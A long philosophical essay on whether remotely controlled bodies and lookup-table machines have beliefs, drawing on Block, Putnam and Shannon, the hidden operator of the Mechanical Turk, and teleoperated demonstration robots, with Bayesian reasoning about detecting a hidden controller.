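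Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call the resulting person Lin, who consists of the robot, the radio, the book and parts of Tex's brain. When her robot body enters Kowloon, Lin may believe she is entering Kowloon even if Tex has never heard of it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to an Apple computer that imitates a Windows machine. The Apple operating system carries out every calculation but can't report what is on the menus in the Windows window. They even accept that if Tex memorised the whole book, he and Lin would be two individuals sharing a brain.

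The body from Mars, the radio and part of the Martian don't make up a mind in the same way, because Jackson and Pettit's Martian supplies the reasons for what the body does, while Tex supplies only labour. If Tex came to hate Kowloon, the robot would still go there as long as he kept following the book, but if the Martian came to hate it, the body might turn round.

In an intermediate case, a conscientious Martian invents a character and keeps a complete record of what she has seen, what she believes and what she wants. The Martian never lets its own wishes interfere and always makes the body do what the record implies. When clouds appear, the Martian adds "she expects rain" to the record. Because the record also contains "she wants to stay dry", the Martian makes the body take an umbrella. These entries play much of the role that everyday psychology gives to a belief and a desire. One could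 object that the Martian, like a novelist, only represents someone as having beliefs. But unlike the Martian, a novelist also makes up the clouds, and can decide on the last page that the heroine never minded the rain. If the record is detailed enough and the Martian merely carries it out, a commonsense functionalist who accepts Lin as a believer will find it hard to explain why this character isn't one too.

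So when a Martian controls the body live, whether the body is a mere puppet or part of a second person depends on how the Martian chooses its movements, and the neighbour can't see how the Martian chooses them.

Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable, but thinks that the Martians' intentions and the computer's distance from the body are misleading details in any case. He argues that shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it in the body's head should not change our opinion of the body's mental life. Without those details, Peacocke's objection is about the list of conditionals, and it applies equally to a machine that looks up every answer in its own table.

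Another reason Byrne wants to leave out the Martians' intentions is that his Ideal Interpreter can't start out knowing anyone's attitudes. If being a marionette meant being controlled by a thinker, she would first have to find out whether the Martians think. But the Martians might be marionettes of Venusians, the Venusians of Plutonians, and so on without end, so she could never reach a final opinion about any of them. Interpretationists who want to exclude marionettes therefore need to describe what is wrong with them without mentioning thinkers. They could say, for instance, that nothing in the system keeps a record of its surroundings that would produce different actions if its goals were different. The Interpreter could check this without forming an opinion about anyone's mind.

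### Blocking the signal

The marionette poses a more immediate problem for dispositionalists, who hold that attitudes are patterns of dispositions. It would take an umbrella if clouds appeared, turn down a fourth coffee and look surprised if the afternoon were sunny, so on their view it seems to have attitudes.

One reply is that the body lacks the dispositions after all, because it would go limp in a metal-lined room that blocked the signal. On this view, it was never disposed to take umbrellas, just as a cardboard figure that someone is holding up has no disposition to stand.

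But dispositions operate only under suitable conditions. Salt is soluble even though it won't dissolve in water that already holds as much salt as it can. A person in a room without oxygen also goes limp, and nobody concludes that she had no beliefs while there was air. Someone who thinks the marionette has beliefs can likewise say that it needs a clear signal, as we need air.

The comparison with oxygen leaves out that the signal from Mars determines each movement, whereas oxygen only makes action possible. The same air keeps one person alive while she picks up her umbrella and another while she leaves hers behind. Reducing someone's oxygen makes her worse at everything and then unconscious, but it doesn't make her do something else for a different purpose. If the Martian sends a different command, the body drops the umbrella, although it has seen the same clouds and nothing else in it has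 changed.

That is a good reason to deny that the body alone has the relevant dispositions, but something larger might still have them. Signals from Houston also determine everything Dennett's body does in Tulsa. If the radio link failed, his body would go limp, but Dennett would still be disposed to dig as soon as someone restored the link. His dispositions belong to a larger whole that includes his brain. A dispositionalist should therefore ask about the larger whole in the Martian case too, by imagining a shielded room big enough for both the body and its controller.

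When a live Martian is in the room, the larger whole has many dispositions that don't fit the woman with the umbrella. The Martian might go to lunch and leave the body slumped in a chair, abandon the project if its government cut the funding, or laugh about the neighbour with its colleagues. Together, these are the dispositions of a Martian playing a part, as Brad the actor was, and a dispositionalist can say so without appealing to architecture.

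This doesn't work for Peacocke's computer, which takes no breaks. In the large room, the body and computer together would go on behaving like an ordinary person for as long as the list lasted. Someone who defines attitudes by outward dispositions alone seems to have to count the combination as a believer. On Schwitzgebel's wider account, it would be at most a borderline case unless it also had the right experiences.

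### Twenty more umbrellas

The neighbour's evidence so far consists of what he has seen her do. Call the hypothesis that she is an ordinary person with her own beliefs O, and the hypothesis that she is a marionette M. The story stipulates that both would produce the same behaviour as long as the signal gets through, so for anything the neighbour observes in the street,

probability of the behaviour if O ÷ probability of the behaviour if M = 1

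If he begins by thinking that O is a million times more probable than M, the odds are still a million to one after he has seen her take an umbrella twenty times, and would be the same after twenty years of varied and surprising conversation. This behaviour is strong evidence against the hypothesis that she moves at random, so it supports the claim that some beliefs or stored information lie behind her movements, but only his prior favours locating them in her.

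The stipulation makes the Martian's task easier than it would really be. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on where the planets are, so a real Martian couldn't make a body hold a normal conversation or play tennis. Her quick replies would then be excellent evidence for O. Anyone who still thought she was a marionette would have to suppose that the controls were closer to Earth or that the signal travelled faster than radio.

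Shielding breaks the tie. Suppose she walks into a copper-lined room. If she is an ordinary person, let the chance that she collapses be 1 in 1,000, and if she is a marionette, let it be 99 in 100. There are two possible results:

| What happens in the room | Probability if O | Probability if M | The result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| She carries on as normal | 0.999 | 0.01 | O, by about 100 to 1 |
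| She collapses | 0.001 | 0.99 | M, by about 1,000 to 1 |

If the odds start at a million to one in favour of O, a single collapse would reduce them to about a thousand to one, still in her favour. A second would make them roughly even, and a third would make them about a thousand to one that she is a marionette. This assumes that the collapses are independent, which they wouldn't be if small rooms make her faint. The neighbour should therefore copy Pfungst and alternate between the copper room and an identical room without the copper, and he shouldn't tell her which is which.

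Hospitals already do something like this test. An MRI scanner normally stands in a room with metal shielding to keep out stray radio signals, and patients inside still follow instructions and complain about the noise. A defender of the marionette hypothesis could answer that the Martians use a different signal that passes through the shielding. Suppose half of M's original probability was for radio and half for a signal that nothing can block. One scan almost eliminates the radio half, and the odds in favour of O rise from a million to one to about two million to one. Further scans hardly raise them, because shielding can't provide evidence against a signal that nothing can block.

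### Whether a low prior is enough

The neighbour's confidence about the woman rests on a prior that summarises a great deal of evidence about other people. Surgeons who open people's heads find brains, and damage to particular parts of the brain regularly affects speech, memory or movement. Anyone defending M would have to explain why the Martians went to so much trouble to fake all this. The prior should be much less favourable for, say, a chess-playing machine at a fair, since someone could be hiding inside.

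In *Robots* (1964), Putnam notes that scientists generally treat an argument from analogy as weak unless they can check its conclusion independently. He saw no such check for the argument that other people are conscious because they are like us. Our evidence that the woman next door is not a marionette is better in this respect. We reason from heads that surgeons have opened, and a doctor could scan hers if it mattered enough.

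This doesn't help people who lived before anyone knew what brains do or had heard of radio, yet it would be strange to say that they didn't know their neighbours had beliefs. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* proposes rejecting any criterion of thinking which implies that people don't think, or that we can't tell whether they do, in cases where we take ourselves to know perfectly well. A requirement to rule out a controller on Mars before ascribing a belief would fail this test. A criterion that lets people ascribe beliefs until they have some reason to suspect a controller would pass. Defeaters ordinarily work this way. You can know from the station clock that it is noon without inspecting its mechanism, but you stop knowing it if someone tells you that the clock has been stuck since yesterday.

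A low prior is enough to settle whether the neighbour should believe that she has beliefs, but it shouldn't satisfy someone who thought that behaviour alone could establish this. Pure interpretationists avoid the difficulty because, on their view, O and M differ only on how she comes to behave as she does, not on whether she has beliefs. They therefore have to accept that the marionette has beliefs.

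Before withdrawing his ascription, the neighbour would have to find that a receiver in her head carried the commands for her movements and that nothing else in her kept information and put it to use. A receiver alone would not be enough, because people with cochlear implants have one, and so did Dennett's body in Tulsa. He should also trace the signal, since her observed behaviour and the inside of her skull would be the same whether it came from her own brain in a vat or from a Martian who was making everything up as it went along. He could keep every belief and desire he had ascribed to her if the signal came from her brain, but if it came from the Martian he should withdraw them and perhaps ascribe a different set to the Martian.

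### Cats that turn out to be robots

We could compare the neighbour with other people, but Putnam had earlier considered a discovery about an entire kind of creature. In "It Ain't Necessarily So" (1962), he supposes that there have never been any real cats. Someone in a control centre on Mars has planned every twitch and meow, and a tiny receiver in each cat's head has carried them out. Putnam was arguing against the claim that "cats are animals" is true simply because of what the words mean. He thought that after the discovery we would still call these things cats but would no longer call them animals.

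Byrne (2021) uses a similar example in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, listing "dogs are Martian robots" among the things a person could believe about dogs. Someone who believed this would be badly wrong, but their belief would still be about dogs, because the word "dog" refers to the same familiar creatures whatever is inside them.

Putnam's conclusion about the word "cat" leaves open what we should say about the cat's mind. When a cat scratches at the door, its owner says that it wants to come in. If she discovered that cats were controlled from Mars, she could treat "want" like "cat", as a word for whatever was going on in the familiar examples, and say that wanting to come in happens partly on Mars. Or she could treat it like "animal", as a word that never really applied to cats, and say that the cat had never wanted to come in.

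If only one of our friends turned out to be a marionette, most of us would probably treat "believe" like "animal". We would say that he had never been fond of us or found our jokes funny, and that somebody on Mars had fooled us. We could still contrast him with everyone else, who would really have beliefs. Putnam's doctors similarly denied that patients with the symptoms of polio but not the virus had the disease.

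If all our friends were marionettes, none of them would be a genuine example of a believer, and it would be less clear that we had been mistaken about what belief is. We would still need to predict whether they would come to dinner, and the easiest way would still be to use words like "think" and "want". Schwitzgebel's "lululieve" would be useful here too. People might keep the word "believe" for this purpose and say that believing is stranger than they had supposed. Even a century later, it might be hard to tell whether they had learned something about belief or changed what the word means.

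Putnam's robots paper suggests that some questions of this kind have no answer for us to discover. He imagines robots whose behaviour psychologists would best explain by the same inner states and laws as ours, and asks whether they would be conscious, which for him includes having thoughts and attitudes. He finds the arguments he reviews on both sides unconvincing, and concludes that we have to decide whether to treat the robots as members of our linguistic community. Until we do, the claim that they are conscious is neither true nor false. Putnam would call them conscious, since he thinks discriminating by whether a body is soft or hard is as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

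The marionette has a weaker claim to beliefs and desires. Putnam discusses the argument that when we laugh at a robot's joke we are enjoying its programmer's wit, just as we enjoy the musician and not the gramophone. He rejects it for robots that can learn, because their programmer built something that could one day make new jokes, rather than writing the jokes. But he agrees that a robot whose brain was only a library of routines, with every detail worked out in advance, would not share our psychology. Peacocke's body fails this standard, and a body that gets its jokes from a Martian comedian fails it even more clearly.

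However, a person can foresee someone's behaviour without choosing it, as when she predicts what her husband will order in a restaurant. Putnam imagines us discovering that we are artefacts and that our superintelligent creators anticipated everything we say. He thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that we are not conscious. If the creators made beings who think and then worked out what those beings would say, the beings still do the thinking.

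### How little everyday psychology requires

*In Defense of Southern Fundamentalism* (1991), by George Graham and Terence Horgan, defends the view that it would take a very strange discovery to show that people have no beliefs. Graham and Horgan call this view "southern fundamentalism". They favour an austere conception of everyday psychology, on which it makes very few claims about inner architecture, over an opulent one, on which it makes substantial claims. If neuroscientists announced that nothing in the brain resembled sentences, most people would still think that their friends had beliefs, and Graham and Horgan think they would be right.

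In an earlier paper, *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) explain how everyday psychology can require so little and still be open to refutation. They divide it into a set of principles and the claim that people satisfy them. One principle is roughly that if someone wants something, thinks a certain action will bring it about, is able to do it, and has no stronger desire or better option, then the desire and beliefs will cause the action, other things being equal. This could be true even if nobody had any desires, just as "all unicorns have horns" could be true in a world without unicorns. If people had no beliefs, they could keep the principles but would have to give up the claim that their descriptions of one another are generally true.

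Horgan and Woodward were answering the eliminativist Paul Churchland, who argued that beliefs probably don't exist because neuroscientists are unlikely to find neat categories in the brain that match them. They reply that no neat match is necessary. Each belief could be a particular brain event even if no general law connected beliefs of that type with any one type of brain event. They add that everyday psychology could be true of Martians with a different chemistry. But they reject the idea that beliefs are merely useful fictions for predicting behaviour, since we also cite beliefs as causes. They accept that some discoveries would be incompatible with everyday psychology, such as the success of a radical behaviourism like B. F. Skinner's, which explains behaviour without inner mental causes.

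If our friends were marionettes of the improvising Martian, the principles would survive, and would even be true of the Martian, but it would be false that our friends have beliefs and desires that cause what they do. Discovering this would be much more damaging than discovering that the brain contains no sentences, because it would rule out the causes themselves and not just one theory of what they are made of. Reactions to imagined cases support Graham and Horgan's austere conception, but they also suggest that it has a limit. Most people would keep ascribing beliefs to a friend whose brain contained no sentences, but would hesitate if the friend's every word came from someone else.

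Reactions of this kind are weaker evidence when the discovery applies to us too. Suppose a surgeon shows you an X-ray of your own head, and it contains only a receiver. You might conclude that your brain is elsewhere, as Dennett did. You could hardly conclude that you have never believed anything, because you would have to believe the surgeon to reach that conclusion.

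## The chess-playing Turk: hidden operators in fact

People have built many machines that a hidden person controlled. The most famous was the Turk, a chess-playing machine that the Hungarian official Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed at the court in Vienna in 1770. A figure in Turkish dress sat behind a chest with a chessboard on top, moved the pieces with its left hand and won most of its games. After Kempelen's death, the showman Johann Maelzel bought the Turk and took it round Europe and America. It burned in Philadelphia in 1854.

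### Inside the chest

Before each game, Maelzel opened the doors of the chest and held a candle behind them, so that the audience could see what looked like clockwork and empty space. Mitchell, whose father was the Turk's last owner, explained in *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* (1857) how the operator stayed hidden. The chest was three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high, and the brass machinery inside it did nothing. The operator sat behind the machinery on a low seat with greased runners, with his legs stretched out behind a drawer that was shorter than it looked. He slid along a pair of rails to stay out of whichever compartment Maelzel was showing.

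Mitchell thought that the operator moved after Maelzel had closed the doors. Evans (1939), in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*, reports that George Allen, a professor who knew Maelzel, corrected Mitchell. According to Allen, the operator changed compartments while the chest still faced the audience. The doors of the larger compartment were still closed, so they hid the operator as he slid across, while Maelzel walked round from the back and pulled out the drawer.

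The operator couldn't see the board above him. The opponent's chessmen contained magnets, and under each square a small iron disc hung on a lever. When the opponent lifted a piece, the disc below it dropped and swung, and when he put the piece down, the disc under its new square rose. The operator copied the move onto a candlelit pegboard and chose his reply. He then guided a pointer over the pegboard, and a pantograph (a linkage that reproduces movements) carried the Turk's arm to the matching square. He also set noisy wheels turning to imitate the sound of clockwork.

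### Working it out from the audience

Long before Mitchell's article, some people had inferred that there was a man in the chest. In *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player* (1821), the young Englishman Robert Willis focused on the key Maelzel used to wind the machine. Clockwork runs for a limited time on one winding. The Turk sometimes made 63 moves on one winding, but at other times Maelzel wound it again after seven moves, or three, or once none at all, and the key always seemed to make the same number of turns. Willis inferred that the key drove nothing. He also drew plans showing how a player of ordinary size could fit inside, which removed the main reason for thinking nobody was there.

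In 1827 two boys on a shed roof in Baltimore saw Maelzel take the top off the chest and a tall man in shirtsleeves climb out. He was William Schlumberger, a chess expert from Alsace. A local newspaper printed the story, but few people believed it, and a Washington paper suggested that Maelzel had invented it for publicity.

The best-known attempt to solve the puzzle is Edgar Allan Poe's essay "Maelzel's Chess-Player", reprinted in *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997). Poe took a good deal from earlier writers, but he had also watched the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and he listed seventeen observations to support his claim that a man was hidden inside.

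Poe's best evidence was about Schlumberger, who travelled with Maelzel and helped to pack the machines. Nobody saw him during a game, and the chess exhibitions stopped when he fell ill in Richmond. A machine run by clockwork alone would not have depended on his health. The New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, which appeared that June, also noted his absences. Poe had heard of a similar coincidence involving an Italian in Kempelen's household.

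Poe also noticed that the Turk rolled its eyes and shook its head only when its next move was obvious. An inventor who wanted the machine to look thoughtful would have had it do this in difficult positions, but a man working the levers would have attention to spare only in easy ones. Poe reasoned just as well about the doors. Maelzel sometimes varied the order in which he opened them, but never in a way that would have exposed a man moving about inside. A fixed order might have been habit, but if the order hadn't mattered, one of the variations would probably have been one that could expose a man eventually.

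Another of Poe's observations is harder to assess. The opponent sat at a separate table, and Maelzel copied the moves between the two boards. About two seconds before the Turk's arm moved, the cloth over its shoulder stirred. If the opponent then took back his last move, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had not yet changed anything on the Turk's board. Poe concluded that someone inside could see the opponent's table. This was a good kind of test because it changed only what someone watching that table would know. But an operator who relied on the iron discs couldn't have seen the opponent take back the move. Perhaps someone signalled to him, or perhaps Poe made the events sound neater than they were.

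Poe sometimes picked out a detail that needed explaining but explained it wrongly. He thought that the six candles on the Turk's cabinet helped a man to see out through gauze in the figure's breast. William Kummer, a later operator, wrote in 1859 that their smoke disguised the smoke from the operator's own candle, which escaped through the turban. Poe also argued that the Turk played left-handed because a man sitting up inside the figure could then work its arm comfortably with his right hand. An 1819 pamphlet, *Observations on the Automaton Chess Player*, had attributed the left-handedness to the inventor's absent-mindedness. Poe's explanation fails if Mitchell was right that the man stayed in the cabinet.

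Chess programs later lost to people for decades, contradicting Poe's weakest argument, that a real chess machine would never lose. He thought that once someone had discovered how to make a machine play, making it win every game would be no harder in principle.

Willis and Poe also believed, wrongly, that no mechanism could play chess. Poe contrasted the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating engine, arguing that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess player has to choose moves and can't know in advance what the opponent will do. But a chess machine needs only a rule for choosing a move in whatever position arises. In 1912 Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that played a simple endgame by itself. Evans still called a chess-playing machine impossible in 1939, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

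### Robots with remote operators

By 1878, a human player in another room was controlling Mephisto, a chess automaton in London, through electrical and mechanical links. Engineers now call this teleoperation and use it with humanoid robots.

In October 2024 Tesla showed its Optimus robots at an event near Los Angeles called "We, Robot", where they mixed with guests and served drinks. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted Optimus would be the biggest product ever. Within days, The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) reported, from unnamed people familiar with the matter, that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the conversations and games, though the robots had walked without outside control.

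Tesla hadn't advertised the operators, according to Fortune (2025), although a voice from at least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. Quartz adds that several guests said they learned of the remote control during the event. Tesla responded to the controversy on 17 October with a video of what the robot could do. A year later Musk described the movements in another Optimus video as "AI, not tele-operated".

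The robotics company 1X disclosed more in advance. *1X Announces Home Trials for NEO Gamma Humanoid Robots* (McKay, 2025) reported that the company's trials in people's homes would rely heavily on human operators. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot called NEO. When the Wall Street Journal tested it, a remote operator performed every task (DroneXL, 2025). The company's website described NEO as autonomous "by default", but said owners could book an expert to guide it through chores it didn't know (quoted in The NESS, 2025). The operators wear virtual-reality headsets, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

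### The same behaviour with different base rates

Remote control is common among demonstration robots. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de IFA 2026 impresionan* (2026) reported that people with controllers were operating almost every humanoid at the IFA electronics fair that September. A month later, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers. In three, the makers stated that the robot was autonomous, and in five they didn't say. These samples are too small to give a precise base rate, the share of demonstration robots that are remotely controlled, but they are enough to make remote control an ordinary possibility.

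Suppose that the woman with the umbrella freezes in the middle of a sentence for ten seconds and then carries on as if nothing had happened. A demonstration robot does the same. Assume, purely for illustration, that in both cases this is 20 times as probable if a remote operator has briefly lost the connection as it is otherwise. Assume also that the odds against remote control begin at a million to one for the woman, as in the marionette case, and are even for the robot. Multiplying the prior odds by 20 gives:

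| | Odds of remote control before the freeze | Odds after it | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman next door | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 50,000 | 0.002% |
| A demonstration robot | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Her neighbour should wonder whether she is ill, while a visitor to the robot's stand should look for an operator.

It can be hard to know which base rate to use. Robert Gilmor, a Baltimore merchant who saw the Turk in May 1827, at first refused to believe in a hidden man, partly because Maelzel's trumpeter and rope-dancers were genuine automata. He later changed his mind. A nineteenth-century *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry, *Automaton*, drew on a known fraud instead. Its author had once caught a travelling showman in Scotland faking a writing figure, and had since suspected fraud in every automaton that seemed to adapt its movements to circumstances. This was the better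 comparison, because the Turk, unlike a trumpeter playing a fixed tune, did adapt to circumstances.

How strongly a machine's behaviour suggests a hidden operator also depends on what machines of the time can do. Poe wrote that if the Turk were a pure machine, it would be the most wonderful invention in history. After playing charades with an Optimus robot, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee wrote in a post that ITC.ua quotes that it was either the greatest demonstration of its kind ever or mostly remote-controlled. Both reasoned that such a performance would be very surprising from a machine of their day. This reasoning stops holding as machines improve. Strong chess from a box no longer suggests that there is a person inside, and tournament organisers now worry that a person who plays too well may be getting moves from a computer.

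### How an operator can give himself away

A delayed response suggests a hidden operator only if an autonomous robot would have responded faster. Operators cause delay because they have to see what is happening and react, and because the signals take time to travel. But heise online's *We, Robots* found the Tesla robots suspicious partly because they spoke without delay and moved so confidently in a dark room.

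Human weaknesses are often better evidence of a hidden operator. Schlumberger sometimes drank too much wine and lost games he should have won. Once, as Maelzel was bringing the Turk out, the audience heard something between a rattle, a cough and a sneeze from inside it. A robot that grows clumsier towards the end of a shift and recovers when the staff change would also suggest a human operator, though a battery change at the same time could explain the same pattern.

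Another test is to cut the robot's wireless connection. If the robot keeps folding laundry, no distant operator is controlling it. If it stops, a person or a program running on a computer elsewhere may have been controlling it, and an investigator would have to find out which. Cutting the connection would not expose someone hidden inside the robot. Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* mentions a report that a Tesla employee with a signalling device stood near each robot, but the employee might have been there just to stop it in an emergency.

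To block an operator's information, a tester has to know how he gets it. In one story, Napoleon wrapped a shawl round the Turk's head and body and still lost to it. Allen thought the story was false, but the shawl would have blocked the view of a man peering through gauze, as Poe imagined, and made no difference to one watching iron discs. Pfungst's blinders exposed Clever Hans because the horse was relying on sight.

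### Whose beliefs and desires they were

A spectator might have said that the Turk saw the threat to its queen and wanted to win. On learning that Schlumberger was hidden inside, the spectator should withdraw both claims about the machine, though it was still true that Schlumberger saw the threat. The spectator was right that the thinking took place inside the Turk, but the wooden figure and its linkages only carried out Schlumberger's decisions.

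The Turk's apparent desire to win can't always be attributed to its hidden operator. Gilmor watched the Turk play Charles Carroll, the last surviving signer of the Declaration of Independence, whom Maelzel greatly admired. When the Turk was about to checkmate Carroll, Maelzel stopped the game on the pretext of adjusting the machinery. Schlumberger, the operator, then played so that Carroll would win.

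With the Tesla robots, the correction should be more selective. If the reports are right, what the robots said to guests expressed the beliefs and desires of employees elsewhere, who may have wanted mainly to do their jobs well. But software in the robots controlled their walking, so learning about the employees would not give a guest a reason to stop thinking that a robot was trying not to bump into him.

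## A machine that looks up every answer in a table

Suppose the Turk's chest had contained an enormous book and a mechanism for turning its pages instead of an operator. Chess experts had spent thousands of years writing the book, choosing a good reply to each opening move an opponent could make, then to each move that might follow, and so on to the end of every possible game. The machine would find the page for the moves so far and play the reply printed there. It would play superbly, and nobody who opened the doors would find a person inside or a signal coming from elsewhere. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use a table like this to show that one can play good chess without being good at chess.

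Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle hold a conversation by looking up each reply in a table. Ned Block developed the idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, where he argued that a machine could match an intelligent person in all its actual and potential behaviour and still have no intelligence. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, so he was also denying that the machine had beliefs.

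### The version of the Turing test that Block attacked

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Some people have treated passing the test as the definition of intelligence. Block thought this definition had obvious flaws, and he fixed them before arguing against it.

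A machine might pass the test by luck, or fail because a fuse had blown, so the behaviourist should define intelligence as a disposition to pass. The definition also depends on the judge. A sharp judge might reject an intelligent machine because of its odd style, while simple programs such as ELIZA have fooled trusting people. Block therefore removed the judge and required only that the machine's replies be sensible. He allowed, for the sake of argument, that a behaviourist could define "sensible" without mentioning minds. Some intelligent people are not disposed to reply sensibly, because they are paralysed or have a reason to seem stupid, but they still have the capacity. On the repaired definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of messages.

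This definition avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. An actor can behave as if in pain without feeling any, but pretending perfectly to be intelligent seems to require intelligence. Block designed his machine to show that something with no intelligence could do it.

### How the machine works

Block first limits the conversation to an hour. There are only so many words in English and only so many that someone can type in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team goes through them all and keeps those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team imagines what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine then works as follows:

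1. The judge types a sentence, such as "Do you think it will rain?"
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps "I've brought my umbrella just in case."
3. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
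4. The machine continues in this way until the hour is over.

Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a tree. Each sentence the judge could type leads to its own branch with a single reply, so the machine stores each shared opening only once.

Block's machine stores a sensible reply to anything the judge might type within the hour, so it would have answered other questions as sensibly as the ones the judge actually asks. A customer could expose the calculator that showed a leaflet's answers by choosing a sum that was not in the leaflet, but the judge can't type a question within the hour that is missing from the machine's table.

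One objection is that the machine works only because the test has a fixed length. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. His critic could answer that people could go on for ever if it weren't for boredom, limited memory and death. Block accepts that this may be true, but to say it the critic has to distinguish people's ability to use language from the memory and motives that limit it. A behaviourist can't appeal to such inner mechanisms.

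The same method would work for a whole body. Sense organs can distinguish only a finite number of stimuli, so only a finite number of sequences of them are possible in a lifetime. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagine a table of how a man called Jones would respond to every possible sequence of light, pressure and so on at the surface of his body over 150 years. They imagine putting the table on a chip inside a creature that looks like Jones, which they call Blockhead. Blockhead would behave as Jones would, taking an umbrella whenever Jones would take one.

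### A cause inside the machine

Block says his machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it as a reply to that exact conversation and deserves the credit. But like Putnam, Block accepts that a machine that could learn might have intelligence of its own.

Unlike the Martian controlling the marionette, Block's programmers don't respond to events as they happen. They never hear the judge's questions, and could all have died a century before the test. The machine would give the same answers in a room shielded from radio signals. Block therefore says his machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, which a two-way radio lacks. Anyone who denies that the marionette has beliefs because the Martian chooses its movements needs another reason to deny that this machine has them.

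Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use Blockhead to test a view they call input-output functionalism. On this view, something has a mind if its insides produce the right behaviour in response to its surroundings, however they do so. Similarly, anything that turns a signal into a suitably bigger one is an amplifier. Unlike behaviourism, the view treats mental states as inner causes. It excludes bodies controlled by distant puppeteers, but it counts Blockhead as having a mind. If Blockhead has no thoughts, input-output functionalism is false, and so is any theory on which the right outward dispositions are enough for belief. Pure interpretationists such as Cameron can reply that Blockhead does have thoughts.

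So a lot depends on whether we should trust the intuition that Blockhead has no thoughts. Block supports this intuition with the case of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He seems a genius until we learn he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson add that someone who can find square roots only by looking them up doesn't fully understand what a square root is.

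These everyday cases show that learning about someone's method can change our opinion of their intelligence. But the chess player wouldn't know what to play against a single grandmaster, and the person with the table of square roots couldn't answer if the number wasn't in it. We may distrust copying and looking things up because people who rely on them usually fail when circumstances change. Blockhead would never fail this way, so the everyday cases support the intuition less than they seem to.

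Block thinks the machine lacks intelligence because its processing is extremely simple, and he doesn't count this kind of processing as thinking. His objection doesn't depend on people having written the machine's replies. He would say the same about an identical machine that arose by cosmic accident, with no programmers.

### The size of the table

Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per character. This means that if you know the text so far, the next character is on average about as uncertain as the toss of a coin. There are then about 2 × 2 = 4 likely ways to continue a text for two characters, 8 for three, and so on. For an exchange of 1,000 characters, or about 200 words, the number of likely strings is

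2^1000 = 10^(1000 × 0.301) ≈ 10^301

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if one atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need the atoms of about 10^221 such universes. Even a table for conversations of 266 characters, or about 50 words, would need more atoms than our universe contains.

The tree needs less space because it stores only one reply to each of the judge's messages. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, the tree has about 2^500 branches, or 10^150, which is still far too many to store. The machine must also be ready for unlikely messages. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) allows the judge up to 500 characters per turn, made up mostly of common words. He estimates that there are about 10^367 possible messages per turn, which comes to more than 10^18,000 entries over fifty turns.

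McDermott points out that the table also has to store the timing of each reply. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would get suspicious if both answers took the same time.

### What the impossibility settles

Block's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could build his machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Such a claim, like Schwitzgebel's about belief, has to hold even for things that could never exist. Someone might instead defend the definition as a scientific law, but it would then be a law of psychology, while the machine is impossible because of physical limits on storing information. Human psychology could be the same in a world with unlimited storage, where the machine could exist.

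But the impossibility matters a great deal when we decide what to believe about things we actually meet. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that Block is right in principle but argues that passing a Turing test is still overwhelming evidence against a memorised table. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In such a proof, one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions, with only a small, known chance of error.

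Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations of a certain length. It might still do well in a few tests by luck. Shieber calculates that its chance of passing more than three quarters of 100 randomly chosen tests is less than 1 in 500. For 1,000 tests, the chance is less than about 1 in 10^27. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, including those that nobody has tried.

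A table could do this only if it stored replies for at least half of them. Shieber estimates, very generously, that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits. At one bit of information per character, a conversation of about 670 characters, which takes less than a minute to speak, has more than 10^200 possible versions. Even if his estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the number of possible five-minute conversations would still exceed the number of bits the universe could store.

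Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, according to modern physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides. For the universe, the limit is about 10^120 bits, which reduces the length of conversation needed to rule out such a table to about 400 characters.

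By Shieber's argument, a lookup table is a much less serious worry in practice than remote control. No one could detect a complete table by talking to it, but such a table cannot exist. A table small enough to exist would almost certainly run out of replies within minutes. A robot at a trade fair could easily have a hidden operator, who could keep replying for a whole shift.

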